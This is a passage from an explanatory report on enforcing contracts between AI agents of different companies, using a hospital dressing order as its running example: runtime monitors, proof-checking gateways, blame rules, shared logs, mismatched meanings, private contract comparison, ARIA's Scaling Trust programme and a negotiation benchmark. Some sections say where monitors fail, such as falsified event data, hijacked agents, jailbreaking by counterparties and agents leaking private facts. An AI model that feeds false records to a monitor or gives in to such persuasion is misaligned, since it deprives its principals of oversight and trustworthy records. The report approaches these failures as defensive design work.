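ContrAgent cannot refute a liveness property, a requirement that something eventually happens, during a run. If the supplier must eventually answer a complaint, that requirement stays pending until the answer comes or the session ends. ContrAgent reminds the agent when the session ends and records a failure if the answer never comes. The hospital and the supplier would therefore have to agree on when the record of an order closes, which could be months away for a standing order.

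A monitor can block an action but can't make an agent act, so if the supplier has handed over nothing by its deadline, there is no tool call to block. Blocking can even make matters worse. If the agent calls the handover tool an hour late, the call breaks the deadline rule and ContrAgent would block it by default, so the parcel would never leave. ContrAgent can also refer a call to a person, which suits deadlines better.

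A monitor also cannot enforce confidentiality directly, but for a different reason. It checks single runs, and the hospital's outbreak can be detected only by comparing runs. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule on each run, such as requiring the hospital's agent to always request standard delivery. This hides the outbreak but prevents the hospital from getting urgent deliveries.

Finally, the verdict is only as reliable as the events that reach the monitor. A packing call that reports a weight of 18 kg passes the check even if the box weighs 25 kg.

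### Requiring a proof before each action

ContrAgent has to check every rule itself almost instantly, so its rules must be simple. Ciliberto and colleagues shift the harder work to the agent, which must attach a mathematical proof to each call. A third party that both signatories trust can run the Airlock, which checks the proofs. The signatories can reduce how much they need to trust this operator by inspecting the Airlock before they sign, using remote attestation, a hardware-backed report of what software a machine is running.

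Suppose a contract caps the spending of the hospital's ordering agent at €2,000, and the agent has already committed €1,700. It tries to place a €280 order, to which the supplier may add a rush fee of up to €50. The total could reach €2,030, so no valid proof exists that the agent will stay within the cap, and the Airlock refuses the call. If the order were for €240, the total could not exceed €1,990, and the agent could provide the proof.

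In general, let C be the contract's clauses, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a tool called with input i in state s could lead to state s′, during the call or at its end. For every state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can observe, the agent must prove two things:

- at least one s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′)
- every s′ that satisfies D(i, s, s′) also satisfies C

Without the first condition, a call that the tool's model does not cover would pass automatically, because it would have no listed outcomes to check. The state may also change while the agent is writing its proof, because the Airlock runs a control routine between calls, for instance to close the contract before its deadline. With each call, the agent states how many steps of this routine may run before the call does, and its proof must hold for any number of steps up to that limit.

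The main theorem states that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. It has four conditions:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The tool models include everything that can really happen during a call, including changes from outside.
- The control routine starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses and keeps it there between calls.
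- The Airlock follows its specification and runs exactly the call that the agent proved safe.

The proof is by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every call or control step that begins in such a state keeps them satisfied throughout.

The protection so far covers only the Airlock's records, but a second theorem extends it to the real world under three further conditions. The records must keep describing the world correctly (fidelity), so a recorded spending limit must limit what the supplier actually charges. The clauses must be strong enough for the protection the parties want (adequacy). The agent must be able to act only through the Airlock (isolation), so it must not have, for example, a private email account from which it could order more dressings. None of the conditions requires the agent to be honest, so the theorem also covers an agent that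 an attacker has taken over.

Ciliberto and colleagues checked their results in Lean, but they report no trial of the scheme in use. They leave open how often agents can find the proofs in time, what resources this takes, and whether the contracts capture what people meant. The guarantees cover safety but not whether the task gets done. For example, an agent that finds no proofs stays within its budget but orders nothing.

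A further theorem lets a contract combine separately verified modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings, provided that using one module causes no change that the other's model rules out. The combined modules cover only one agent's tools, so the scheme still covers only one agent under one contract. In the hospital's Airlock, the supplier's and the carrier's agents are part of the outside world, and the tool models must allow for whatever they might do. The hospital's agent could prove that it will not overspend, but it could prove that the dressings will arrive only if the model assumed that the other two agents would keep their promises.

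### A rule of blame

Damera and colleagues, working with a warehouse robot, count a failure against a component only if the component's assumption had held at every moment up to and including the failure. If a neighbouring component broke that assumption first, the blame can pass to that neighbour.

Suppose again that the hospital must order by noon. If it does, the supplier must hand over a parcel of at most 20 kg within four hours. If the carrier gets such a parcel by hour 17, it must deliver it within six hours.

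#### A late handover after a late order

The hospital orders at hour 13, the supplier hands over a light parcel at hour 19, and the carrier delivers it at hour 28. The supplier takes six hours instead of four, but its contract assumes an order by noon, so its delay is not a breach. The carrier takes nine hours instead of six, but its contract assumes it receives the parcel by hour 17, so its delay is not a breach either. The hospital misses the first deadline, so it is responsible for the whole delay.

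This is harsh, because an order one hour late did not cause two companies to lose five hours between them. The rule establishes who was released from a promise, not who caused the delay. The hospital can protect itself by asking for a second promise that covers late orders, such as a handover within five hours. The supplier would then have been in breach from hour 18.

The order of events also matters when the assumption fails after the supplier has missed its deadline. Suppose the supplier's contract assumes the hospital will not change the delivery address that day. The hospital orders at noon, the supplier misses its deadline at hour 16, and the hospital changes the address at hour 18. Under the rule of Damera and colleagues, the supplier is in breach. But in the algebra of contracts, an assumption applies to the whole run, so the later change of address excuses the delay. ContrAgent's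 check of a finished record also works this way, although its live check could have reported the breach before the address changed. The parties should state in the contract which reading applies, or a company in breach will have a reason to look for any later violation by the other side.

#### Two failures on one order

Suppose the order arrives at noon. The supplier hands over the parcel at 16:30, half an hour late, and the carrier takes seven hours, delivering it at 23:30. The carrier's assumption held, because it had the parcel before 17:00. Both companies have therefore broken their contracts, and the dressings have missed the 22:00 deadline.

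Each company can argue that its own delay made no difference. If the supplier had been on time, the dressings would still have arrived at 23:00, and if the carrier had been on time, they would still have arrived at 22:30. Damera and colleagues attribute a breach of the robot's safety distance to the first condition that failed, which here would mean blaming the supplier for the late delivery. That is enough to show engineers what to repair first, but in a dispute between companies it would clear the carrier, which was also late. The checker should report separately whether each contract was broken and leave the division of costs to the legal agreement.

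Blame is harder to assign when both sides fail at once. Suppose the van and the parcel are both due at the ramp at 16:00, each company's contract assumes that the other will be there, and neither turns up. Each assumption fails at the same moment as the guarantee that depends on it. Damera and colleagues give this case its own label and assign responsibility by a fixed ranking, in which the perception system comes before the drive. A fixed ranking of companies would blame the same one every time. The parties can avoid most ties by staggering the deadlines, so that the van is due at 15:45 regardless and the parcel is due at 16:00 if the van has come. If neither turns up, the carrier is clearly in breach, but the supplier escapes blame even though its parcel was not ready either.

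### When each company holds part of the record

These verdicts all presuppose someone who knows every time and weight. In a simple version of the order, the companies' own logs would contain the following:

| Quantity | Hospital | Supplier | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order time | yes | yes | no |
| Handover time | no | yes | yes |
| Weight | on delivery | yes | yes |
| Delivery time | yes | no | yes |

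Checking the supplier's contract requires the order time, the handover time and the weight, and only the supplier has all three. Likewise, only the carrier has all the data needed to check its own contract. The hospital can check the composed promise of delivery within ten hours, but to find who broke it, the hospital needs the others' records and the separate contracts, with responsibilities attached. In Collet and colleagues' approach, these contracts remain available while the system runs.

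Times in the combined logs may be inconsistent because the companies' clocks can differ. Suppose the hospital logs the order at 12:00, the carrier logs the handover at 16:03, and their clocks may differ by up to five minutes. The supplier then took between 3 hours 58 minutes and 4 hours 8 minutes, so the logs can't establish whether it met its four-hour limit. If d is the measured time and ε the largest possible difference between the clocks, a breach of a limit L is certain only if d − ε > L, and compliance is certain only if d + ε ≤ L. Using one clock for both events removes the difference, but only the supplier records both, and it benefits from a shorter measured time.

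Missing entries need the same caution. If the hospital asks for the carrier's handover scan and gets nothing, the supplier may never have handed over the parcel, or the scanner may have been off or the carrier's server down. Song argues that a missing record or a failed lookup doesn't prove that an event didn't happen, and adds "indeterminate" to the verdicts of pass and fail. Song's method counts an indeterminate verdict on a safety rule as a failure. With several companies, the contract must also state whose failure it is. The natural choice is the company that had to keep the record, since otherwise a carrier could avoid blame by switching off its scanner.

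The hardest difference to repair is the loss of a single owner's power over every agent in the system, which Reid and colleagues call unilateral reach. By the time the hospital finds a breach, the supplier may already have cut its last roll of dressing to the wrong size. ContrAgent can withhold a tool's result from the agent if the result violates an assumption, but it cannot undo what the tool did. The company taking an irreversible action therefore has to run the check on its own side before it acts. Alternatively, the parties can split the action into a reservation and a confirmation. The hospital's agent could place a reservation that lapses after 30 minutes unless the agent confirms it, and both companies could run their checks in the meantime.

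### Who should run the checks

The parties can each check their own agents, keep a shared log or appoint a neutral checker. The choice depends on what they are willing to entrust to whom:

| Arrangement | What the parties must trust | What others learn | Can it prevent a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on each side | Each company runs the agreed rules and records events truthfully | Only the verdicts | Yes, if the company lets the check block its agent |
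| Shared log | Each company enters true events, and the log's keeper neither alters nor withholds them | Every reader learns the entries | No |
| Neutral checker | The checker's software works, its operator keeps it running, and its inputs are true | The checker receives everything the contract covers | Yes, for actions that must pass through it |

Checks that each company runs on its own side need the fewest resources and reveal the least, but they are also the easiest to falsify, because each company judges itself on records that only it holds in full. ContrAgent makes these checks somewhat safer, since the same record and rules always give the same verdict. After a dispute, the hospital could demand the supplier's record and replay it. It would still have to trust the record, but not the supplier's judgement.

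A shared log makes records harder to change later. If the supplier and the carrier both sign one handover entry when the driver takes the parcel, they cannot afterwards claim different times. But a hospital that can read every handover time can also work out how fast its supplier packs, and may use that in the next price negotiation. The log also shows a breach only after it has happened.

A neutral checker can stop a breach without either company judging itself, but it needs the most access. The Airlock holds the money in escrow and any documents the contract protects, and the agent runs inside it. If the Airlock fails, the agent's work stops. When the agent's model runs at an outside provider, that provider receives whatever the agent sends it. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that, before signing, the parties record who is responsible for each remaining assumption, what evidence supports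 it, and how to respond if it fails. For the dressings, the carrier might be responsible for its scanners and the payment service for its charge limits.

For routine orders, the hospital and its partners could combine checks on each side with jointly signed records of the order, the handover and the delivery. These records cover the times the contracts depend on and keep everything else private. A neutral checker is worth using for the few actions that are both damaging and hard to reverse, such as releasing a large payment. All three arrangements depend on someone measuring the parcel correctly, so the supplier and the carrier should weigh it together on one scale at the ramp and enter the result in the record they both sign.

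## Agreeing on meanings without revealing too much

A record that two companies sign is useful only if they mean the same thing by it. Suppose the carrier counts a parcel as "delivered" when the driver leaves it at the hospital's loading bay, but the hospital counts it as delivered when the ward receives it. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence, which occurs when agents from different organisations attach different meanings to the same field names, status flags, units or deadlines.

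A program can then compose the contracts correctly and still confirm the wrong outcome. For example, the noon order must arrive by 8 p.m. The supplier hands it over by 2 p.m. and the carrier has six hours, so the composed contract guarantees t_d ≤ 20. One evening the driver leaves the parcel at the bay at 7:20 p.m., and the carrier's agent reports a delivery. The hospital's agent closes the order, and every monitor reports success because 7:20 p.m. is before 8 p.m. But the porters who serve the bay went home at 6 p.m., so the parcel stays there overnight and the ward runs out.

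The error comes from using one variable for two events. Let t_b be the hour at which the driver leaves the parcel at the bay, and t_w the hour at which the ward receives it. The carrier promises t_b ≤ t_h + 6, while the hospital's goal is t_w ≤ 20. With separate variables, composition gives t_b ≤ 20 and no limit at all on t_w, so a program that checks refinement would reject the contracts. The missing party is the hospital's own porter. Suppose a porter stays until 8 p.m. and takes any parcel that arrives by 7 p.m. to the ward within an hour. Then

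t_w ≤ t_b + 1 ≤ t_h + 7

and the supplier has to hand over the parcel by 1 p.m. instead of 2 p.m.

Companies should therefore give two quantities different names until they have established that the quantities are the same. If one name stands for two events, the calculation still succeeds and nobody notices the mistake, whereas using two names for one event makes the calculation fail visibly, so somebody adds the missing link.

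Writing the contract in mathematics does not solve this problem, although Incer Romeo reports that academics recommend formal specifications over natural language to avoid ambiguity. The constraint t_d ≤ 20 is already formal, but it only specifies how t_d relates to other numbers, not which event in the hospital t_d stands for.

### Correct format, wrong meaning

A shared message format doesn't solve it either. If the format requires a field called "delivered_at" to contain a time on a 24-hour clock, "19:20" passes the check whichever event the sender meant. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of fields that can differ in meaning even when both sides follow the same format. The failure goes unnoticed because each agent acts sensibly on its own interpretation. They also cite a warning from OWASP, a software security organisation, that an adversary could exploit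 such differences. For instance, a carrier paid per delivery could gain from the looser meaning.

The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter shows that a correctly formatted file can still have the wrong content. Lockheed Martin Astronautics developed and operated the spacecraft, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. The orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to slow its flywheels, and each firing slightly changed its course. A ground program calculated the push from each firing and wrote it to a file for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a written interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program used pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so a push of 44.5 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 10, and the navigators read it as 10 newton-seconds.

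For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files, partly because of format errors. Engineers fixed those errors by April 1999. Within a week the navigators could see that the files understated the effect of the thrusters, but they pursued the discrepancy by email instead of through the formal procedure for reporting anomalies. The orbiter reached Mars on 23 September. It was meant to pass 226 km above the surface and could survive no lower than 80 km. Later calculations put its actual altitude at 57 km.

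The specification gave both organisations the same definition, so this is not a pure case of semantic divergence. The program broke the specification, and nobody caught the error in time. NASA found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. The board also listed eight contributing causes, including too few navigators and poor communication, so the wrong unit does not explain the loss by itself. But the case shows that a written definition needs a test that follows the data to its final use. A unit label in the file would have helped only if the program had written the unit it actually used.

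### Defining terms and testing them together

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations define key terms such as "delivery" and "authorise payment" in their agreement. A useful definition specifies an observable event, the party that records it, the unit of measurement and the clock used for timestamps. The hospital and the carrier could replace "delivered" with "left at bay", for the driver's scan at the dock, and "received by ward", for a nurse's scan upstairs.

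Every company has to accept these definitions and adapt its systems to them, so the hospital can't do this alone. The wards now need scanners as well as software changes. The work per company falls as the group grows. Twenty companies would need 190 translations if each pair worked out its own, but only 20 if each company translated its terms into one common list. Reid and colleagues base their case for a shared vocabulary on how misunderstandings arise, and do not measure how many errors it prevents.

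They also recommend that the agreement require joint evaluation exercises, in which the companies test their agents as one system. These tests should focus on cases where two meanings give different answers. If parcels reach an unattended bay on 5% of orders, 20 random trial orders have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including no such case. The companies should therefore write these cases themselves: nobody is at the bay, one of three boxes is missing, or the wrong ward signs for the parcel. After each case, every agent reports whether the order counts as delivered, and people investigate any disagreement.

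Joint tests take staff time from all the companies at once. They also give up part of the benefit of composition, which lets the supplier and the carrier check their agents separately. A new model may apply an old definition differently, so replacing an agent calls for a new joint test even if the contracts have not changed. The evidence for such tests is better than for vocabularies, but it comes from hindsight. After the orbiter was lost, NASA's board recommended checking all data passed between JPL and Lockheed Martin for its next Mars mission against the specification. Trial runs also exposed wrong limits in the robot contracts of Damera and colleagues.

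Reid and colleagues say that whoever operates the shared infrastructure should provide a realistic environment for joint tests, both before and after the agents start work. Somebody has to pay to build and update it. Tests can also miss disagreements about meaning if the environment is too simple. If its programmers represent delivery as a single switch from "no" to "yes", the carrier's agent and the hospital's agent will always agree, even if they mean different things by "delivered". The simulated hospital therefore needs a bay, a ward and a porter who is sometimes absent. Reid and colleagues report no trial of such an environment for this purpose, so companies should compare its results with those from a few real orders.

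### What a contract gives away

Clear terms make a contract more useful to partners, but also more revealing. An assumption that the hospital sends at most 40 orders a day shows the supplier's capacity. "Handover by 5 p.m." shows when the carrier's last van leaves. If an agent's contract assumes that incoming messages contain no hidden instructions, an attacker learns to try hidden instructions first. An assumption that a particular provider's service is available can reveal which model the agent runs on, and a surcharge condition can reveal how a company sets its prices. Yet the parties cannot leave assumptions out, because the quotient is sound only if the neighbours have stated theirs.

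#### Publishing only the interface

The simplest way to reveal less is to publish a contract that covers only what crosses the supplier's boundary. The supplier first writes contracts for its own steps. Suppose it takes up to 5 minutes to check the stock, 25 to fetch the boxes and 20 to pack them. Composing these contracts shows that an order placed at noon is ready by 12:50. The supplier then removes the internal variables, rounds the result up to 1 p.m. and publishes only the deadline, the weight limit and the noon cutoff.

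The calculation takes less than a second for linear conditions like these. Rounding is a bigger drawback, because each company's hidden margin leaves less time for the others. If the supplier had rounded up to 1:30 p.m., the parcel could have reached the bay at 7:30 p.m., half an hour after the porter's cutoff, and stayed there overnight.

The hospital still learns every published limit, and it may learn more from experience. If the carrier's scans show that parcels usually leave by 12:50, the supplier's margin is no longer secret. The method also cannot hide a condition that outsiders have to meet, so the supplier has to disclose its 40-order limit even if it keeps the number of packers behind that limit private.

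#### Conditional certificates

A partner may want evidence for a company's promise without seeing the company's records. Engineers face a similar problem when machines from different makers connect in use. Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* describes such machines as connecting "as equals", in combinations that nobody can fully predict during development. No single manufacturer can therefore complete the safety case in advance. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, leave part of the check until the machines connect.

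Schneider and Trapp, in *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems*, explain how to specify these certificates, turn them into models a machine can evaluate, and use them for safety checks during operation. A certificate links guarantees to "demands", which play the same role as the assumptions in an agent contract. According to *WAP* (2021), safety experts, an independent organisation or an authorised body must first check the whole safety argument by hand, with evidence for every claim. The certificate contains several variants because different guarantees hold under different conditions.

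The carrier's certificate could have two variants:

| The carrier assumes | The carrier guarantees |
|---|---|
| handover by 5 p.m., at most 20 kg, a porter at the bay | delivery to the porter within six hours of handover |
| handover by 5 p.m., at most 20 kg, no porter at the bay | notice to the hospital by 8 p.m. and delivery at 7 a.m. the next day |

An auditor examines the carrier's route records, its vans and its tests of the dispatch agent, then signs the certificate. For each order, the supplier's system gives the handover time and weight, and the hospital's system reports whether a porter is on duty. A program compares these facts with the table and selects the variant that applies. If no porter is on duty, the hospital knows it must send someone before the van leaves.

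The main expense is the auditor's time, not computing. It recurs whenever the evidence goes out of date, which may happen when the carrier changes its agent's model. The hospital never sees the evidence, but the auditor sees all of it, and everyone who uses the certificate sees the conditions. The choice of variant can also reveal information. If the carrier used a slower variant on days when it was short of drivers, its customers would know about every shortage.

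The facts a program checks for each order can be sensitive. Reid and colleagues suggest verifiable claims with selective disclosure, often based on cryptography, which let an agent prove that it has enough funds without revealing its account balance. The hospital could use the same method to prove that it can pay for an order without revealing its budget.

### Comparing two secret specifications

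Cryptography can go further and let two companies check that their contracts fit without showing them to each other. *ppSAT* (Luo, Judson and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that does this for formulas made of true-or-false variables. The program finds out whether any choice of values makes the whole formula true, which is known as the satisfiability problem, or SAT.

Suppose the supplier and the carrier want to know whether every handover that the supplier's contract permits also meets the carrier's assumption. They put the question the other way round and look for a permitted handover that violates it. They use three variables: e means that the handover happens by 1 p.m., l that it happens by 5 p.m., and w that the parcel weighs at most 20 kg. Each line of the formula, called a clause, must be true:

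| Clause | Source | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ¬e ∨ l | public | a handover by 1 p.m. is also a handover by 5 p.m. |
| e | supplier's secret | the handover happens by 1 p.m. |
| w | supplier's secret | the parcel weighs at most 20 kg |
| ¬l ∨ ¬w | carrier's secret | the handover is too late or the parcel is too heavy |

The supplier's clauses make e and w true, and the public clause then makes l true. The carrier's clause then cannot be satisfied, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the contracts fit. If the supplier had not promised a weight limit, the solver could set w to false and satisfy every clause, which would show that the supplier may hand over a parcel the carrier does not accept.

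*BlindMarket* (2026) applies the method to trade in chip designs between companies that do not trust each other. It divides the method into a sharing phase and a solving phase. In the sharing phase, each company turns its clauses into two tables, one for variables that appear plainly and one for variables that appear with "not". It then splits the tables into encoded shares, which mean nothing to either company alone. In the solving phase, the two companies' computers jointly search for a solution, using garbled circuits to calculate with values that neither can read.

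An ordinary solver looks for forced values, guesses when there are none, and backtracks after a contradiction. The pattern of guesses and backtracking would reveal a good deal about the formulas. Luo and colleagues therefore make the program carry out every type of step in every round, in the same order, and discard the results it doesn't need. The program reveals only the final answer and, if the parties want it, the solution.

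This secrecy makes solving much slower. An unsatisfiable formula with 1,000 variables and 1,000 clauses took about 50 minutes (3,019.7 seconds) on a fast network. Luo and colleagues also used 232 small problems from genetics. Kissat, an ordinary solver that has access to the whole formula, solved 231 of them within 0.02 seconds and the last within a second. For many of the larger ones, the private solver's estimated times exceeded the limit of 200,000 seconds (about 2.3 days).

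*Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving SAT Solving* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to ppSAT that adds clause learning, which records why an attempt failed so that the solver can avoid repeating it. On SATLIB, a varied collection of test problems, the new solver solved 84% of instances, compared with 28% for ppSAT. Within 1,000 seconds, it solved 36%, compared with 4% for ppSAT.

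Delivery contracts may be easier than these tests. A time to the nearest quarter of an hour needs only seven true-or-false variables, and the companies can run the check once per contract instead of once per order. Many promises, including all four clauses in the table, also have the form "if these things, then that", which logicians call a Horn clause. Ordinary computers can solve even large formulas of this kind quickly, and *pp-horn* describes a private solver for only these formulas.

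#### What the private check still reveals

The answer itself reveals information. When the carrier learns that the contracts fit, it also learns that the supplier promises a parcel of at most 20 kg. A dishonest carrier could learn more by repeating the check with false limits. If the supplier's true limit were a whole number from 1 to 20 kg, five checks would be enough to find it. Luo and colleagues assume that each party follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can, so their proof does not cover this attack. The supplier should refuse repeated checks unless there is a good reason for them.

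The basic method also reveals how many clauses each company has, although a company can disguise the number by adding clauses that are always true. If the program stops as soon as it has an answer, both sides learn how long the search took. To prevent this, they can add a random delay or agree on a fixed running time, at the risk of getting no answer. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet explain in practical terms how much a company loses by revealing the running time. *IVeri* (2022), which checks rules across computer networks with different owners, gives up more secrecy for speed. Both sides see the steps of the search, but the variables are shuffled so that neither side knows which variable a step involves.

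The companies could instead use secure hardware, sending their contracts to a program on a protected chip, which compares them and returns the answer. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme document from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes this approach as already practical but with weaker guarantees. It describes cryptography of the kind in ppSAT as "not practical yet for many applications", but usable now for important tasks that can tolerate delay. A check that companies run once before signing a contract is such a task.

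The private check still requires common definitions, because Luo and colleagues assume that the parties have already agreed on what every variable means. If the carrier uses w for the weight of the packed parcel but the supplier uses it for the weight of the dressings alone, the private check will be just as wrong as an open comparison. The error will also be harder to correct, because neither company can read the other's clauses and notice the difference.

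### Agents that write in sentences

Interface contracts, conditional certificates and private checks all use conditions that a program can evaluate, but agents built on language models often communicate in free text. ARIA considers it an open question whether two agents can interact safely in natural language or whether their communication should be constrained.

Suppose the hospital's agent writes, "Please get these to the ward before the evening round." Someone must turn that sentence into values before a program can compose it with the carrier's contract. The carrier's agent could fill in a form with the place (ward) and the latest hour (8 p.m.) and send it back. Ordinary code at the hospital would compare the form with the order, and only the form would bind the parties. This check would catch an agent that took "evening round" to mean 10 p.m., but the two organisations would still need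 shared definitions and joint tests to make sure they mean the same thing by "ward". A request that fits no field, such as "leave it with the night nurse if the porter has gone", should have no force until people at both organisations have added it to the contract.

Certificates have a similar limit. An auditor can inspect code that rejects parcels over 20 kg and certify the rule with some confidence. But the auditor can offer only test results for an agent's judgement of whether a message counts as consent, and those results apply only to the agent and the kinds of message tested.

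Free text can also reveal what the other methods keep secret. The supplier may hide its packing times behind an interface contract, but its agent may later write, "We have just one packer today." Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on models trained to serve a single user may fail to recognise what is private to their organisation. Telling the agent to keep information private may not be enough, as Mireshghallah and colleagues showed in their study of meeting summaries.

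The supplier can reduce this risk by giving its sales agent the published contract but not the figures behind it. An agent given only the 1 p.m. deadline cannot disclose that packing takes 20 minutes. If the agent has to check whether the warehouse can take another order, a separate program can read the packing schedule and return only yes or no.

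## Who writes the specification, and how it is negotiated

Someone has to write a contract before a company can publish it or check it against a partner's. The hospital's stores manager wants the wards never to run out of dressings and does not want to pay too much for them, but she does not think in terms of constraints like t_d ≤ 20.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) divides the path from such wishes to a completed order into four steps:

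| Step | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gathering | one user's loose wishes | a security policy for that user's agent |
| Negotiation | each party's security policy | a policy that the parties share |
| Security reasoning | the shared policy | the protocol that the agents run |
| Reporting | the record of the run | a short, convincing statement |

A security policy limits what an agent may do, including what it may spend and disclose. ARIA treats the division into steps as a useful abstraction, and a single tool may cover several of them.

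### How each step can go wrong

The manager tells her agent, "We must never run out of dressings." The agent turns this into a policy: order when the stock falls below 40 boxes, and spend at most €2,000 per order. The policy counts all sizes together, so when the burns unit opens its last box of large dressings, the agent orders nothing because 60 boxes of small ones remain. ARIA wants tools that draw missing details out of the user, and one question about sizes would have been enough here. But the agent has to pick the right question, because if it asks forty, the manager will start agreeing without reading them.

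Suppose the supplier will accept €1,700 or more, so any price from there up to the hospital's limit of €2,000 satisfies both policies. The supplier's agent writes, "Tell me your maximum and I'll find you the best package." If the hospital's agent answers truthfully, it will probably pay €2,000. It may also mention the outbreak to explain the hurry. ARIA warns that talking to outside parties exposes an agent to persuasion and to jailbreaking (messages designed to make a model ignore its rules). Ordinary code can reject any price above €2,000, but it can't detect a bad deal below that limit, such as €1,990.

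ARIA's outline divides security reasoning into three parts. A designer describes the protocol as if there were a third party everyone trusted, a solver replaces that third party with cryptography, and an implementer writes the code. Suppose the parties agree that the supplier may learn whether the hospital can afford an order, but not its budget. A third party would take the price and the budget and answer yes or no, and cryptography can compute the same answer. If the implementer then adds the error message "€280 over budget", the supplier can subtract €280 from its price to find the budget, even though the design and the cryptography were both sound.

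The report can mislead by leaving things out. "Delivered at 7:20 p.m., price within the limit, no data disclosed" may be true even if the agent paid a €50 rush fee on every order that week. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a vendor's draft protocol for disputes between agents, also rejects the assumption that a valid cryptographic proof shows that a party has satisfied its contract. For example, a carrier can prove that a nurse scanned the box even if it contains the wrong size.

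Errors also carry over, because each step takes the previous result as given. A program can check the protocol against the shared policy, but that check will not detect that the policy omits sizes. If each step is right 95% of the time when all earlier steps were right, all four steps are right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

### What the programme has funded and shown

The Scaling Trust programme has a budget of £49.8 million for open-source tools, fundamental research and the Arena, a competition in which agents must complete tasks with other teams' agents. The organisers will score each agent on both completing its task and keeping to its security policy, so an agent that refuses every deal cannot win. Red teams may enter solely to make other agents break their policies. The initial prize pool is £8 million.

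Most of the results are still to come. From December 2025 to February 2026, ARIA funded 14 short exploratory projects, including one on formally verified coordination led by Kiran Gopinathan, a co-designer of Pact. It has since selected its first tooling and research projects, and applications remain open. ARIA now expects to launch the Arena in early 2027 instead of the third quarter of 2026, as it had planned. Three partners are building it, and a first specification is out, but there are no competition results yet.

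In ARIA's interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro reports that, in an exploratory project, two agents could negotiate a useful contract, turn it into a program and enforce it on a blockchain. He says that agents can do in seconds what takes people months or years. The interview shows that this can happen but gives no success rates. A blockchain also can't detect whether a box has reached the ward.

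### Agents that negotiate their own contracts

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) provides better evidence on negotiation. In its experiment, language-model agents agreed on contracts and then played a game under them.

Earlier research left agents much less to negotiate. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues reported in 2024 that formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas among agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all of them lose if everyone does. Suppose two carriers share the hospital's dock. If both leave promptly, each earns 3. If both linger, each earns 1. If only one lingers, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Lingering pays better whatever the other carrier does. Now add a contract under which a carrier that lingers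 pays the other an amount θ:

| | Other leaves promptly | Other lingers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave promptly | 3 | θ |
| Linger | 4 − θ | 1 |

If θ is more than 1, leaving promptly gives a higher payoff in both columns. According to Wyse and colleagues, agents in this line of research negotiated only a parameter such as θ, while the rest of the contract was already in place.

#### The game

In CT-Bench, a test that Wyse and colleagues built, two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of 4 × 4 squares from the top left corner to the bottom right. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips for the neutral corners. Players score only if they reach the goal, which earns them 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over. The shortest route takes six moves, so each player can finish with ten chips and 70 points,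 for a combined 140.

On 20 of the 80 boards, each player can reach the goal alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the asymmetric boards, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

In the main version, the players do not swap chips. They promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, and they can break these promises. This resembles trade between companies, where one side often pays early and benefits late. Before the first move, the players may also negotiate a contract in up to eight turns. The experiment compared three forms:

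- In a square contract, the players list the squares that each will pay for on the other's behalf. A language model writes the list as structured data, both players confirm it, and code makes the payments. A player who has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
- In a conversation contract, the players make the same kind of deal, but the only record is their negotiation in ordinary language. At each move, a judge, also a language model, reads it and decides whether the deal covers that move.
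- In a points contract, each player can promise up to 20 of its final points to the other if it reaches the goal. Code makes the transfer.

Six models took part: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, and two sizes of Qwen 3. Each played against a copy of itself. These are the averages across the models:

| Contract | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Both players reached the goal | Both did better than alone (asymmetric boards) |
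|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Square | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Conversation | 75% | 57% | 9% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 10% |

The square contract helped most with the models that had cooperated least without it. The share of games in which both players finished rose from 26% to 68% with the smaller Qwen model and from 43% to 76% with GPT-4.1. With Llama Maverick, it was already 95% without a contract and was 94% with one.

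#### Why ordinary language did worse

Only three of the 1,155 moves that the judge approved under conversation contracts were mistakes, so the judge was not the problem. This figure does not cover moves it refused. The agreements were no worse either. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both forms of contract covered about 2.6 of the four squares the players needed per game, and the players had to arrange the rest during play.

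Agents proposed 3.0 further deals per game when their contract was a list of squares, but only 1.4 when it was a conversation. Both players reached the goal in 79% of games with a list, 46% with a conversation and 61% with no contract. When agents turned down a deal, they cited their contract 94% of the time if it was a conversation and 74% of the time if it was a list. They apparently took a vague agreement to cover more than it did. Gaps are easier to see in a list of squares, which is a practical argument for formal contracts even when a judge can read ordinary language well.

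#### The weaker and the stronger party

The players were worst at finding mutually beneficial deals when only one of them needed help. Suppose Red can reach the goal on its own in six moves, for 70 points, but Blue needs a red chip for one of its moves. If Red uses its own chip for that move, Red finishes with 65 points, 5 fewer than if it hadn't helped, and Blue finishes with 75. If Blue promises Red 10 points for the help, Red ends up with 75 and Blue with 65, compared with 70 and 0 without a deal. Any transfer of more than 5 points, up to the limit of 20, leaves both better off.

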